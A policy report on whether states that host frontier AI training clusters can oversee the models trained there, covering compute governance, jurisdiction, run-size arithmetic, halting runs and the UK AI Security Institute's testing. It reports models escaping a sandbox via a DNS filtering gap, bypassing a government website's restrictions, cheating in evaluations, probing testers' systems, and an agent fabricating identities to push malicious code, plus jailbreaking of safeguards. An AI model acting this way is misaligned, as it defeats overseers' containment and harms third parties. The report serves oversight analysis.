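# Can States That Host Frontier AI Training Clusters Evaluate and Oversee the Models?

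## What hosting a training cluster means and what overseeing a model requires

Companies train the most capable AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. The United States has most of these chips, but several other states, especially in the Gulf, are building very large data centres, mostly for foreign companies.

A government might own a tract of desert and the power station beside it, and lease the land to a company that builds and runs a data center there. The chips come from an American designer and a Taiwanese factory. A foreign AI company rents them for three months to train a new model, and most of the engineers doing the training have never visited the country. The government can see the buildings and read the electricity meter. It would also like to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a bank, and whether the safeguards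 against such uses hold, but it can't learn this from the buildings or the meter. The campus that American and Emirati companies are building in Abu Dhabi follows roughly this arrangement.

How much does hosting the training cluster help such a government evaluate and control the model if it has few evaluators, auditors and technical regulators of its own?

### Who holds what inside the data centre

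The *host state* is the state where the data centre is located, whoever owns or uses it. The *operator* is the company that runs the data centre. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and keeps it afterwards, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The chip supplier also matters, because its home government can forbid the sale of the chips. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google trains models in its own data centres, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon as close enough to need extra scrutiny.

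*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A *training cluster* is a large set of linked chips that work together on one model. Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Software runs enormous amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The finished weights are the model. They fit in a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model wherever there are suitable chips. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

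An outsider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that peak they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. Running a single copy of the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. The developer therefore depends on a very large site for some months, after which it can transfer the weights to another country and serve its customers from there.

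*Model evaluation* means testing a model for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies, and checking how strong its safeguards are. Evaluators set the model tasks, question it, and try to persuade it to do things it should refuse. The amount of compute used to train a model is a rough indicator of what these tests might find, but it cannot replace them.

### The case that hosting gives leverage

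The idea that governments could steer AI through its hardware took its present form in early 2024 with *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits Tim Hwang with one of the first treatments, in 2018. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone can copy them almost for free, and a method cannot be withdrawn once it is published. Chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that a regulator can use. Large clusters are detectable, because they need power, cooling and permits. Chips are excludable, because whoever possesses one can prevent others from using it, for example by unplugging it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is also concentrated, because one Taiwanese company,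 TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

They derive three powers from these properties. A government could gain *visibility* into who is training what, change the *allocation* of compute between projects, and use access to compute for *enforcement* by cutting off those who break the rules. They favour acting at the training stage because acting later would be too late for the worst risks. A copy of a trained model can run on a small number of chips, thieves can steal the weights, and no regulator could find every place where a model is in use.

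Heim and colleagues added that the law could make the operator an intermediary, as it does with banks in the fight against money laundering, because the operator already knows its customers and measures their usage to bill them. The operator would secure the site, keep records, verify some facts about what customers do, and refuse or withdraw service when a regulator instructs it to. A host state could write such duties into the operator's licence, for example by requiring a report of every training run above some size and forbidding the operator to serve a developer that lacks an approval. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins wrote in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI compute on their territory are probably better placed to impose their rules on AI systems.

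By 2026 this reasoning had become part of the case for building data centres. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) collects the claims of those who want a large European buildout. They claim that training models in Europe would give safety laws firmer jurisdictional grounds than only selling them there, and that states that host the infrastructure tend to get a say in the rules that govern it. The paper leaves open how much leverage remains if foreigners control everything from chip design to the models.

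Only two of the four properties clearly belong to the host, which can detect a large cluster and count its chips. Supply-chain concentration gives power to the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which can use it as easily against a host as for it. Excludability belongs first to the operator, so the host must act through a company that may also answer to another government. Competition between states weakens the host's power further, as Heim and colleagues warn that a state which tightens its rules alone may lose customers to states with laxer ones. They compare the temptation to undercut other states with Ireland's low corporate tax. A half-built campus cannot move, but a developer renting chips often can, and how easily it finds others depends on how scarce chips are at the time.

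The argument also has a gap, which its proponents acknowledge. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside it. Operators can probably tell a large training run from other work and measure its size, but Heim and colleagues say that an operator currently has to see a developer's code and data to check whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. The original case for governing compute is about finding and stopping training runs, and somebody else has to decide which ones to stop.

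### Three rival views

Some writers think the host's power is largely nominal. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, start from international law, under which a state can claim authority over activity on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. A data centre outside the United States with an American operator therefore falls under two governments. They stress that claiming jurisdiction does not bring control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, gives the example of Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. This leaves it an alternative if the United States or China applies pressure, but also exposes machines on its soil to both countries' laws.

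Buying a "sovereign" package from a foreign supplier may not change much. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that label and concludes that the products add some domestic control but often rearrange the dependence. Brookings (2026) finds choke points at every layer of AI, including talent and governance, and recommends that states manage their dependence through alliances and diverse suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" for a state that controls some layers and relies on foreigners for the rest. That seems a fairer description than "hollow", because a host that can withhold land and electricity has a real, if blunt, veto even when foreigners own the chips.

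Others would leave oversight to the developer's home state, where the company's managers are and where courts can most easily reach them. The United States used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and to share the results of safety tests. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could satisfy American requirements by reporting to the government of the allied country where the customer is domiciled. The country hosting the data centre would then not receive the reports unless the customer was also domiciled there.

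The home state puts its own interests first, which is a problem for hosts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and hosts that had counted on it had no say in the decision. In June 2026, The Future Society reports, an American directive made Anthropic cut off non-American access to its two most capable models days after their release. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expected newer AI states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to hesitate before joining an American-led regime, mainly for fear that it would hold back their own industries.

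The third, more optimistic view treats missing expertise as an ordinary shortage. A state without evaluators can contract with foreign ones, recruit them into a new agency, or train its own citizens. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would verify compliance with rules on compute and how others could trust the verifiers. On this view, a state can at least find the verifiers, given a budget and a few years. States have done something similar before. The United Arab Emirates, for example, built its nuclear regulator with foreign experts.

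### Access, skill, legal power and independence

*Oversight* means the ability to learn what a model can do, judge whether that is acceptable, and make the developer act on the judgement. It requires access to the model, the skill to interpret what evaluators find, the legal power to compel the developer, and independence from it.

An evaluator may only be able to type questions and read answers, as a customer does, or may also be able to inspect the model's weights and training records. The Future Society notes that independent auditors need this deeper access to catch serious risks, and that developers routinely refuse it for fear of exposing trade secrets and weights. One remedy is a sealed, verifiable enclave where auditors can examine a model without its weights leaving. The enclave would need only tens to low hundreds of chips, so a state does not need a giant cluster to have one. Hosting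 a cluster has a more limited benefit. If the weights are already in a local data centre, setting aside part of it for auditors requires less of the developer than shipping the weights elsewhere.

A secure room for testing a model is of little use to a government that has no skilled testers. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the tester set the task badly, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Skilled testers without access to the model can design the right test, but they have to take the developer's word for the result.

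States often have legal power without the other requirements, because passing a law is easier than training people to apply it. Huynh describes how India, in February 2026, required large platforms to use automated tools that catch unlawful material. Some months later the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India leading users to child sexual abuse material. Within a day the government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content and to explain itself within a week. The government had the authority to do this, but it could not inspect the company's review system and learned of the failure from journalists. An agency with good testers and no powers has a different problem. It can report a serious danger to the developer but cannot require the developer to act, and the developer can refuse to let it test again.

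Of the requirements for oversight, independence is the one that hosting is most likely to compromise. Heim and colleagues worry that an operator and a developer with shared finances have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. A host that has put public money into the site and wants to attract the next tenant has a milder form of the same incentive. Opinions differ on how much separation is necessary. Heim and colleagues propose that the US Commerce Department handle both industrial opportunity and AI risk, arguing that this would be a balanced approach. That may work in a large government that faces courts, a legislature and a hostile press. But where the same few officials recruit the tenant, own part of the site and appoint the regulator, any finding against the developer also counts against their own project.

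### Why skill is hard to buy

A theory from business research gives reasons to doubt that skill is, as it appears, the easiest of the four requirements to buy. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. They called this ability *absorptive capacity* and defined it as recognising the value of new information, taking it in and applying it. Part of their evidence comes from psychological research on how people learn by attaching new ideas to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who were learning LISP as their first language.

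An organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its members' capacities. A firm can appoint a "gatekeeper", an expert who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but the colleagues must know enough to understand. Even if they do, relying on a single gatekeeper works poorly when a field changes fast and nobody can predict where a new fact will matter. Hiring and consulting also have limits, because much of what makes knowledge usable is familiarity with the organisation's own routines and problems, which newcomers acquire slowly.

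The most awkward part of the theory is that a firm that knows little about a field cannot recognize the signs that the field is becoming important. It therefore sees no reason to invest in learning, and catching up gets harder with each year of delay. Cohen and Levinthal write that a firm "needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately." They call the extreme case "lockout".

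Their theory was about companies that innovate for profit. A regulator does not have to invent anything, but it does have to recognise valuable outside information, which is the first part of their definition. Suppose a ministry hires two evaluation firms, and they disagree about whether a model is safe to release. If nobody in the ministry can tell whose tests were better, it will probably choose by reputation, or by which answer suits the project. If it hires a third firm to settle the question, it has to judge that firm's work too. In their theory, a firm's own research also matters more when the knowledge is harder to absorb. Testing frontier models looks like a hard case, because methods change within months and the developers hold much of the know-how.

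Repeatedly buying evaluations may weaken a state's own ability to do them. In *The Big Con*, Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that governments which rely on consultants lose abilities they once had. Radanović (2024), in *Book Review*, reports that their central question is what happens to an organisation's brain when somebody else does the work. In The New Republic's *How Consultants Mangle Government*, Mazzucato distinguishes advice at the margins, such as how to arrange the catering, from work central to what a government does, such as the Covid-19 testing and tracing for which Britain used Deloitte. A state that contracts out all its model evaluations would be outsourcing central work.

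A state can still use foreign help. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about buying capacity apply only to capacity that must fit with the organisation's other activities, so a state could reasonably buy a well-defined test, such as one of whether a model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent. Choosing the tests, questioning a result and deciding whether to halt a release are harder to outsource. By the same theory, foreign specialists who spend years inside a regulator, debating real decisions with local colleagues, add to what the organisation knows, while a firm that visits only to run its tests may add only a report. Because the learning is slow and cumulative, a state that waits until the cluster is running to look for evaluators will face its first hard decisions when its staff are least able to question outside advice.

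## What a host state can see and stop at the data centre

Both the host state and the operator's home state have jurisdiction over a data centre with a foreign operator. The host's jurisdiction rests on the *territorial principle*, and the home state's on the *nationality principle*. The territorial principle allows a host to require permits, inspect the site and demand records of what the operator's customers do there. It also extends to conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside the host state.

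Governments cannot act on these two claims in the same way. A state may make rules for its companies abroad, but it generally may not send officers into another country to enforce them without that country's consent. American inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, even if an American company runs it. They seldom need to, because an American court can fine the parent company at home. The host's police can enter the building, but the people who hold the passwords may be in the United States. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A third government may also have a claim if the data belong to its residents.

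If a host orders an American operator to produce the records of a training run and the US government forbids it to comply, the operator has to break one country's law. It will probably obey the government that can hurt it more, which is likely to be the US government if the operator earns most of its revenue in the United States and needs American export licences for its chips. A host can also agree to give up part of its jurisdiction, as Saudi Arabia proposes to do in "data embassies", where another state's law would apply.

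Territorial jurisdiction matters most to states that have no other leverage over the developers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the United States has jurisdiction over the developers and the European Union has jurisdiction over a market they want to sell in. A small state with neither can still regulate the machines on its territory, if it hosts any.

### Where the data centres are and who runs them

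In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed the data centres where anybody can rent AI chips. They searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and listed every "cloud region", a group of connected data centres in one area. For each region they checked whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips used for AI. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. China had 27 such regions and the United States 22, but the newest chip, the H100, was available only in eight American regions and one Dutch one.

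In these results, the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none of which offered AI chips, and Saudi Arabia had one region with a chip from 2017.

A second Oxford census, in 2025, added three European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers counted 225 regions and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the chips were suitable for training, while the other nine had only chips better suited to running finished models. Some of the growth since 2023 comes from adding those companies. The researchers reserved their highest level of "compute sovereignty" for countries whose own companies operate the data centres on their territory. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries reached it.

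Both censuses count cloud regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. Cloud companies keep the quantities secret, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would supply a figure. The 2023 census also left out Google's own AI chips and all private clusters. The omission of private clusters matters more here. A campus that serves one developer is not a public cloud region, so a state could host one of the world's largest training clusters and still be what Lehdonvirta and colleagues call a "Compute Desert".

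Richardson and colleagues started from individual projects instead. They searched 193 countries for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds, using an AI search tool to find sources and then reviewing the data by hand. Their search ended in the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operate 18% of these projects by number and 48% by value. Among projects that the sources described as having AI uses, the American share by value is 56%. Domestic companies operate 11% of the whole sample by value and Chinese companies operate 5%. The researchers think the Chinese figure is too low because Chinese projects are harder to find. Only five countries, including Saudi Arabia, had both American and Chinese operators.

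These figures are rough. The researchers use money as a stand-in for computing power, since few projects disclose their chips, and some of the planned projects may never open. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. The main finding holds despite this gap, because the American share of the sample would still be 48% if none of the unidentified operators were American, and 84% if all of them were. The search's end date is a bigger problem for the Gulf, because it came before American and Emirati companies announced the Abu Dhabi campus.

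The best public source on newer sites is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures a site's size by its *IT power*, the electrical capacity available to the computers, in megawatts (MW). The table shows three of the largest sites it tracks outside the United States and China. Epoch AI does not cover every site, so others may belong in the table.

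| Site | Host | Operator's nationality | Does the host have a body that tests models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya (473 MW) | Malaysia | Singaporean | None known |
| DayOne Kempas | Malaysia | Singaporean | None known |
| Stargate UAE (first 200 MW due in December 2026) | United Arab Emirates | American (OpenAI and Oracle); the Emirati firm G42 probably owns the chips | Yes, a testing laboratory |

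The table simplifies nationality. DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore but began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data centre company. All three sites are small by American standards. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in operation, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 MW. The Emirati figure is a projection. In mid-November, Epoch AI still counted no working capacity at the Emirati site, and its latest satellite image of the site was a year old.

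### What meters and records reveal

Even an outsider with satellite images can learn a good deal about a data centre. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the visible cooling equipment or, if it knows the type and number of chips, by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. It reckons that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

A host should do much better than that. It issues the building permits, its customs officers see the chips arrive, and its electricity company reads the meter. But data centres use only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, because chips stand idle at times and need maintenance. A load that stays near the maximum for weeks suggests a big training run, but it could also come from a dozen customers running smaller jobs.

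To tell these apart, the host needs the operator's records. Heim and colleagues reviewed what operators collect and how easily a customer could falsify it. Names, addresses and payment details are easy to fake, at least in part. Billing records, which show what hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, are very hard to fake because the operator produces them. The operator also monitors power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running. A customer could disguise these patterns by rearranging its software, but the work would probably run more slowly, which is expensive on a cluster this size.

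Heim and colleagues expect operators to recognise a large training run by its patterns of network traffic and load. In the main phase of training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and must combine their results before any of them can take the next step. This produces heavy, regular traffic among all the machines. When a company serves a finished model to customers, small groups of chips work separately, and the load rises and falls with customers' daily activity.

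That judgement dates from 2024, and the distinction has since become harder to draw. Developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. During the attempts, the chips run the model much as they would for a customer. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system the company uses to track its research work covers this kind of sampling, along with evaluations and data processing. An operator that looked only for the old pattern could miss much of the training that now gives a frontier model its abilities.

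Encryption hides the content of all this work from a host that taps the cables leaving the site, though the host can still see how much data passes, when, and between which addresses. The data must be readable inside the machine while the chips work on them, so an operator who controls the machine could in principle read them there. With *confidential computing*, the processor prevents this by keeping a customer's code and data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. This appeals to developers worried that a foreign operator or government will steal their weights, but it also makes it harder for a host to inspect the work.

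But the same technology might help a regulator. A sealed processor can issue a signed statement about the code it is running, and Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could one day use such statements to prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. For example, a developer might prove that it ran a particular safety evaluation on a particular model. This use of signed statements would need further development, and the host would still need someone who could judge whether the evaluation was worth running.

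### Estimating the size of a training run

With a chip count and a little information from the operator, a host can work out how fast a run is growing:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed reached (utilisation) × time

Stargate UAE gives realistic numbers for an example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects that the first 200 MW will have the computing power of 253,000 H100 chips, and mentions reported export agreements that would allow purchases of 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If the first phase contains 100,000 chips, each would equal about 2.5 H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so each new chip would perform about 2.5 × 10^15. According to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, the companies say they will install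 Nvidia's GB300 systems, whose chips are rated at about that speed.

At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would then perform

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would pass 10^25 operations after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and 10^26 after a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the 2023 US executive order required reports above 10^26.

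The estimate depends on its assumptions. These chips work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trains that way could halve the times. A run that uses a quarter of the cluster would need about 46 days to reach 10^26. Someone who knows only the site's power could estimate, with Epoch AI's usual margin of error, that the full cluster would take between about 8 and 16 days. A host with billing records would know the number of chips and the hours, so it could narrow this range considerably and would have to guess only the arithmetic format and the utilisation.

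Because the times are short, a run can start, pass both thresholds and finish before an operator's monthly report arrives. If companies had to report large runs only after the fact, the host would learn about models that already exist. To have any say beforehand, the host would need notice before a run begins, and someone in the government would have to be ready to read it within days.

The host can learn only that a large run is under way, even from a perfect estimate of its size. Two runs of equal size can produce very different models, depending on the data, the methods and any later training. A run that fails also uses as much electricity per day as one that succeeds.

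### Stopping a run

A host state that objects to what it learns about a training run can order the electricity company to cut power to the data centre. This would disrupt every customer at the site, which may include hospitals or ministries, and backup generators could keep some of the machines running. The developer would lose little of its work, since companies save copies of a model at intervals during training in case of hardware failures. The state could instead revoke a permit, but the operator can usually appeal, and a 12-day training run may well finish before the hearing.

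Ordering the operator to close one customer's account is more precise. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because operators already routinely control who can use their hardware. They do not think an operator can yet stop one particular model without disrupting the customer's other work, unless it can see the customer's code or data. A host worried about one OpenAI model may therefore have to order the operator to close OpenAI's whole account.

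The developer can stop a training run, and OpenAI had to in September 2026. On 20 September, one of its research models was training on a search task and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no live connection. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

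OpenAI later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's new Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and the company designed it to halt the output if Control Room itself breaks down.

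No host state could match this by cutting the power. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which took at least 18 minutes in September, but OpenAI did have a monitor that detected the problem. If the run had been in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government would probably have seen nothing unusual, because the model's requests to the chatbot would have involved very little data compared with the normal traffic, and the chips would have drawn about the same power before and after the escape.

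The episode is less reassuring about leaving the matter to the developer. OpenAI decided whether to pause, what the pause covered, and when the problem was fixed. Governments may also hear about incidents late. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities heard of it only in September.

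A host state's order also applies only within its borders. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in 80 seconds. To continue training there, the developer also needs other files, which may be several times larger and might add a few minutes to the transfer.

The harder part of moving a training run is finding enough free chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of about 1,019,000 H100s, and projects a quarter of that for the first phase in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could probably finish the model in Texas, though it would lose time and money by pushing other work aside. A threat by the host to stop a run might be more effective if the Emirati site grows to the equivalent of about two million H100s by early 2028, as Epoch AI expects,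 because OpenAI might then have no other site that large. However, American sites are growing too.

Only the developer can stop a model everywhere it runs, so a host state should require the developer to agree, before it rents any chips, to halt a run on request. Even a government with few experts could check part of that commitment by ordering a drill and timing how long the site's power consumption takes to drop, since it should fall sharply when a large run stops. The drill would not show whether the same model was still running elsewhere.

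## Who tests frontier models now, from Britain's AI Security Institute to private evaluators

A government that has the right to halt a training run still needs to know when to do so. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model well enough to advise it. One of the largest inside any government is Britain's AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up in November 2023. It is a useful comparison for a host state because Britain built its testing capacity without first hosting frontier training clusters.

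### Money, people and clearances

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British government's total backing for the institute at £360 million and the 2026 budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that a stronger American programme would cost up to $84 million, roughly one year of the British institute's budget.

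Any state that can pay for a giant data centre can afford a budget like the institute's, but hiring the staff is harder. Senior leaders aside, the institute's staff earn up to £145,000, including a "technical talent allowance" on top of base salary. Paying a hundred people the maximum would take £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. A Gulf ministry could easily pay more than the institute does, but it is less clear that it could offer the other things the institute advertises to recruits, such as unreleased models to work on, expert colleagues and direct influence on policy. In July 2026, a minister announced that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

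The AI Security Institute hires technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsors their visas, but some posts need security clearance. According to its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually at least ten. Clearance matters because the people who know most about chemical weapons or state hacking often work with secrets. A host that recruited its testers from abroad and copied the ten-year rule would wait a decade to clear the first of them. It could relax the rule. It could also rely on clearances from the testers' home governments, but those governments would then have a say in who worked for it.

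### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute's biology tests show what this money and staff are for. They measure whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

An evaluation begins with an agreement between the developer and the AI Security Institute. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind and memoranda of understanding between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with the institute. Such memoranda record what both sides intend to do and are not normally enforceable in court. The developer then gives the testers access to a version of the model before release. For some tests, the institute works with the developer's outer filters switched off to measure the most the model can do.

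Testers also need questions that the model has not seen before, since it can answer familiar ones from memory. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. A raw score means little by itself, so the institute also gave the questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38%. In 2022 models scored about 40% below this baseline, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above it, or roughly 61% of the marks.

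A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The institute therefore normally runs each task ten times. If the model's true success rate on a question is one half, the standard error after ten attempts is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points, which is too much to say anything about that question. Averaged over 280 such questions, the error from this source falls to about one point. Repetition does nothing about a badly written question, which will be just as bad the tenth time.

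Someone who can answer questions about biology may still be unable to carry out an experiment, so the institute also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that it lacks something essential. The institute checked the scores by having selected protocols tried in a laboratory. It also compared people without a scientific background who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. Those using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about one in three succeeded with a model's help. A host could run the question set with a secure room and a few good programmers, but the comparison with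 human beginners also requires recruits, biologists and a laboratory.

Testers have to read what a model did before they trust its score. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In one case it described, staff had set up a test wrongly and made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. An inexperienced tester might have recorded only that the model had failed the task. Scores also depend on how much computing testers allow, so a model can score low because it was given too little.

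A separate team tries to break the models' safeguards. In May 2026 its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Strong safeguards make this harder, and the institute found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. But it has found a way through the safeguards of every system it has tested.

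The institute sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. The developer decides whether the fixes are good enough and when to release the model. According to Beaumont, joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute publishes some of its results and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies.

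This kind of testing can itself do harm. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 the institute ran 122 cyber tests in which AI agents had internet access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

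Britain's AI Security Institute stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and new test designs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute resumed most of its work at the start of October. A new testing body in a host state would face the same danger of a model escaping, but with less experience, and would have to explain any escape to foreign victims and their governments.

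### Why developers let the British in

None of this depends on where developers train their models. Britain has one advantage that most hosts lack, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic also submit their models. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

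Beaumont, who directs the institute, says that developers keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. The explanation is plausible, though he has an interest in giving it. The companies get their safeguards tested by skilled attackers with links to the intelligence services, and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. A host state new to testing has no such record. It could offer land and electricity instead, and perhaps get access written into a lease, but it would then have to show that its testers deserved more than superficial access.

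The institute relies on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It also cannot require a developer to fix a fault or delay a release. It is unclear how much companies tell the institute about training. The institute's website mentions privileged access to their development approaches, while The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if developers discuss their safety methods but withhold the rest.

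It is also hard for outsiders to know which companies refuse access. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given access to their recent main models before release. Six months earlier, when asked in a parliamentary question specifically about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, he had answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces that answer.

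Critics want Parliament to add legal powers. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop a dangerous system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

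The European Union already has some of these powers. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. A company that fears a fine has a reason to hand over only what the law demands. It may show more to a research body that cannot punish it, for as long as the relationship suits both sides. The Ada Lovelace proposal deals with part of this problem by giving the powers to a regulator, though developers would still wonder how much the testers told the regulator.

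Even a developer willing to give testers access may have to withdraw it. The American order of June 2026 that cut off foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. On that wording, it also covered the institute's British testers. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone until 1 July, when the government lifted the controls. Researchers at the University of Surrey concluded that states should negotiate guarantees of access with other governments and not rely on commercial contracts. A host state may be better placed than Britain to get such a guarantee if the American government wants the data centre built and the host makes the guarantee a condition.

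### An American centre tests a Chinese model

The institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has access agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are also voluntary, and The Next Web notes that they have no basis in statute and do not let the government block a release.

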